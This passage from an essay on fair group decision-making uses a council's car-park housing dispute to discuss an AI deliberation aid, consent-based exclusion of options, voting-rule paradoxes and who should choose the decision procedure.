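One proposed tool, called an AI Reflector, would use a language model to ask each person to reconsider their view, offering arguments, testimony or facts against it. The model would then summarise where the group agrees and which disagreements look irreconcilable. The tool might not predict anyone's votes.

This suits a public meeting well, but Revel and Pénigaud's own comparison of methods lists the Reflector as not interpretable. The carer can ask how a combination rule counted his ranking, but if the system writes a free summary, he can see that the disabled bays are missing but not why. The model can also influence people in the first stage, before they contribute, because it chooses which arguments to show them.

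A committee can still cite a text as a mandate even if it is called an aid to reflection. The council could make this harder by printing the intended use on the document and circulating W with a rival draft, since the committee would find it awkward to quote one of two texts as the voice of the people.

### Asking what people could accept

The council eventually has to decide what happens to the car park. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group could rule out unacceptable options and leave the final choice to somebody else. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they consent to. The result can be several options, one or none.

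They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people consent to it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists. In the minority case, they adapt the proportional veto core by requiring that nobody in the blocking coalition consents to the text.

The extra condition makes a difference for A to E. Suppose each of them consents to any text they score 6 or higher.

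| Text | Who consents | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| X (majority's text) | A, B, C | D and E |
| Y (qualified) | A, B, C, D | Nobody |
| W (more qualified) | A, B, C, D | Nobody |
| Z (bland) | Nobody | A, B and C |

Under the original veto core, A, B, C and D could block W. Now they can't, because they consent to it, so neither Y nor W is blocked. The council may choose either, and it has to defend that choice itself instead of attributing it to a formula.

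Dong and colleagues also require that whenever the method excludes an option, the voters or options responsible can be identified. This makes the result easier to check. In a neighbourhood of thirty people, it could also reveal who blocked a popular plan, so the council might publish the size of a coalition without naming its members.

E consents to neither surviving text, so "societal consent" doesn't mean everyone's consent. Four of the five residents consent to Y and W, and three consent to X. A support threshold of 90% would exclude every text, 70% would allow Y and W, and 60% would also allow X if support were the only test. Dong and colleagues say the right threshold depends on the application, so someone has to set it.

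### Who decides how to decide

People who disagree about the flats may also disagree about the threshold, the combination rule and whether people on the waiting list count, because the answers affect who wins. If the council puts these questions to a vote, it first has to decide who may vote and how to count the votes, which are the questions the vote was meant to settle. Another vote to decide them would raise the same questions again.

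Voting first on which voting rule to use can repeat the original dispute. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four people rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a has the most first places, but b wins the Borda count by 9 points to 8. If the seven vote on the rule and know which option each rule would elect, the four who want a will choose the rule that elects it.

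The vote is more useful if it comes before anyone knows what is at stake. Residents could choose one rule for every consultation over the next five years, before the council names any sites. Someone who might be in the majority one year and the minority the next has reason to want a rule that treats both decently. But homeowners may still guess that most disputes will be about new housing, and the council will still have chosen who could vote.

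The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed a test for voting rules in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). A voting rule is self-stable if people using it to decide whether to replace it would keep it over any alternative. Self-stability removes one kind of inconsistency but doesn't establish fairness, since a unanimity rule passes the test whenever a single person benefits from keeping it.

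A neutral procedure would make the vote unnecessary, if one existed. For two options, one nearly does. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (possibly a tie), and lets one changed vote break a tie. With more options, equal treatment no longer narrows the choice to one method. The mean, the product, the minimum and the Schulze method all treat A to E alike and favor no text in advance, yet they choose four different texts.

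Procedures can also contain assumptions that their designers never state. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and identified several largely unspoken assumptions that the teams shared. The researchers suggest that alternatives might come from outside the technology industry. A council that buys a finished product has the same problem, because the supplier may have settled disputed questions without noticing.

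The remaining option is for an accountable body to choose the rule openly. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its method of allocating donated kidneys. In several rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and advocates debated how to weigh waiting time, age, urgency and expected benefit. The final formula uses ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. By their account, the process took 20 years, which is far too long for a decision about a car park.

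Someone can always ask who gave the body its authority, so this doesn't logically end the regress. In practice, the answer is an election or a law that existed before the dispute and that people can use to challenge the decision. A group statement can't supply that authority.

The council is accountable to its voters, but it owns the land, and future tenants from the next town can't vote it out. A body without a stake in the site, such as an independent planning inspector, would be a better choice than the council to decide who counts. The council could then publish the rule, the threshold and its reasons before it opens any replies, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

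Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that citizens accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. This makes openness more important, because that belief can be mistaken, and an authority that wanted easy acceptance could settle for a process that only appears fair. Residents need the record of votes, withdrawals and rejected drafts to judge whether the process was fair.

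If the council adopts W, it should do so in its own name. It could write, "The council has decided to build a smaller block, and 18 of the 30 residents who wrote to us supported this text," which makes clear who made the decision and how much support the text had. "We, the residents, have agreed on a smaller block" would be false, and it would leave the four who said no with nobody to hold responsible.
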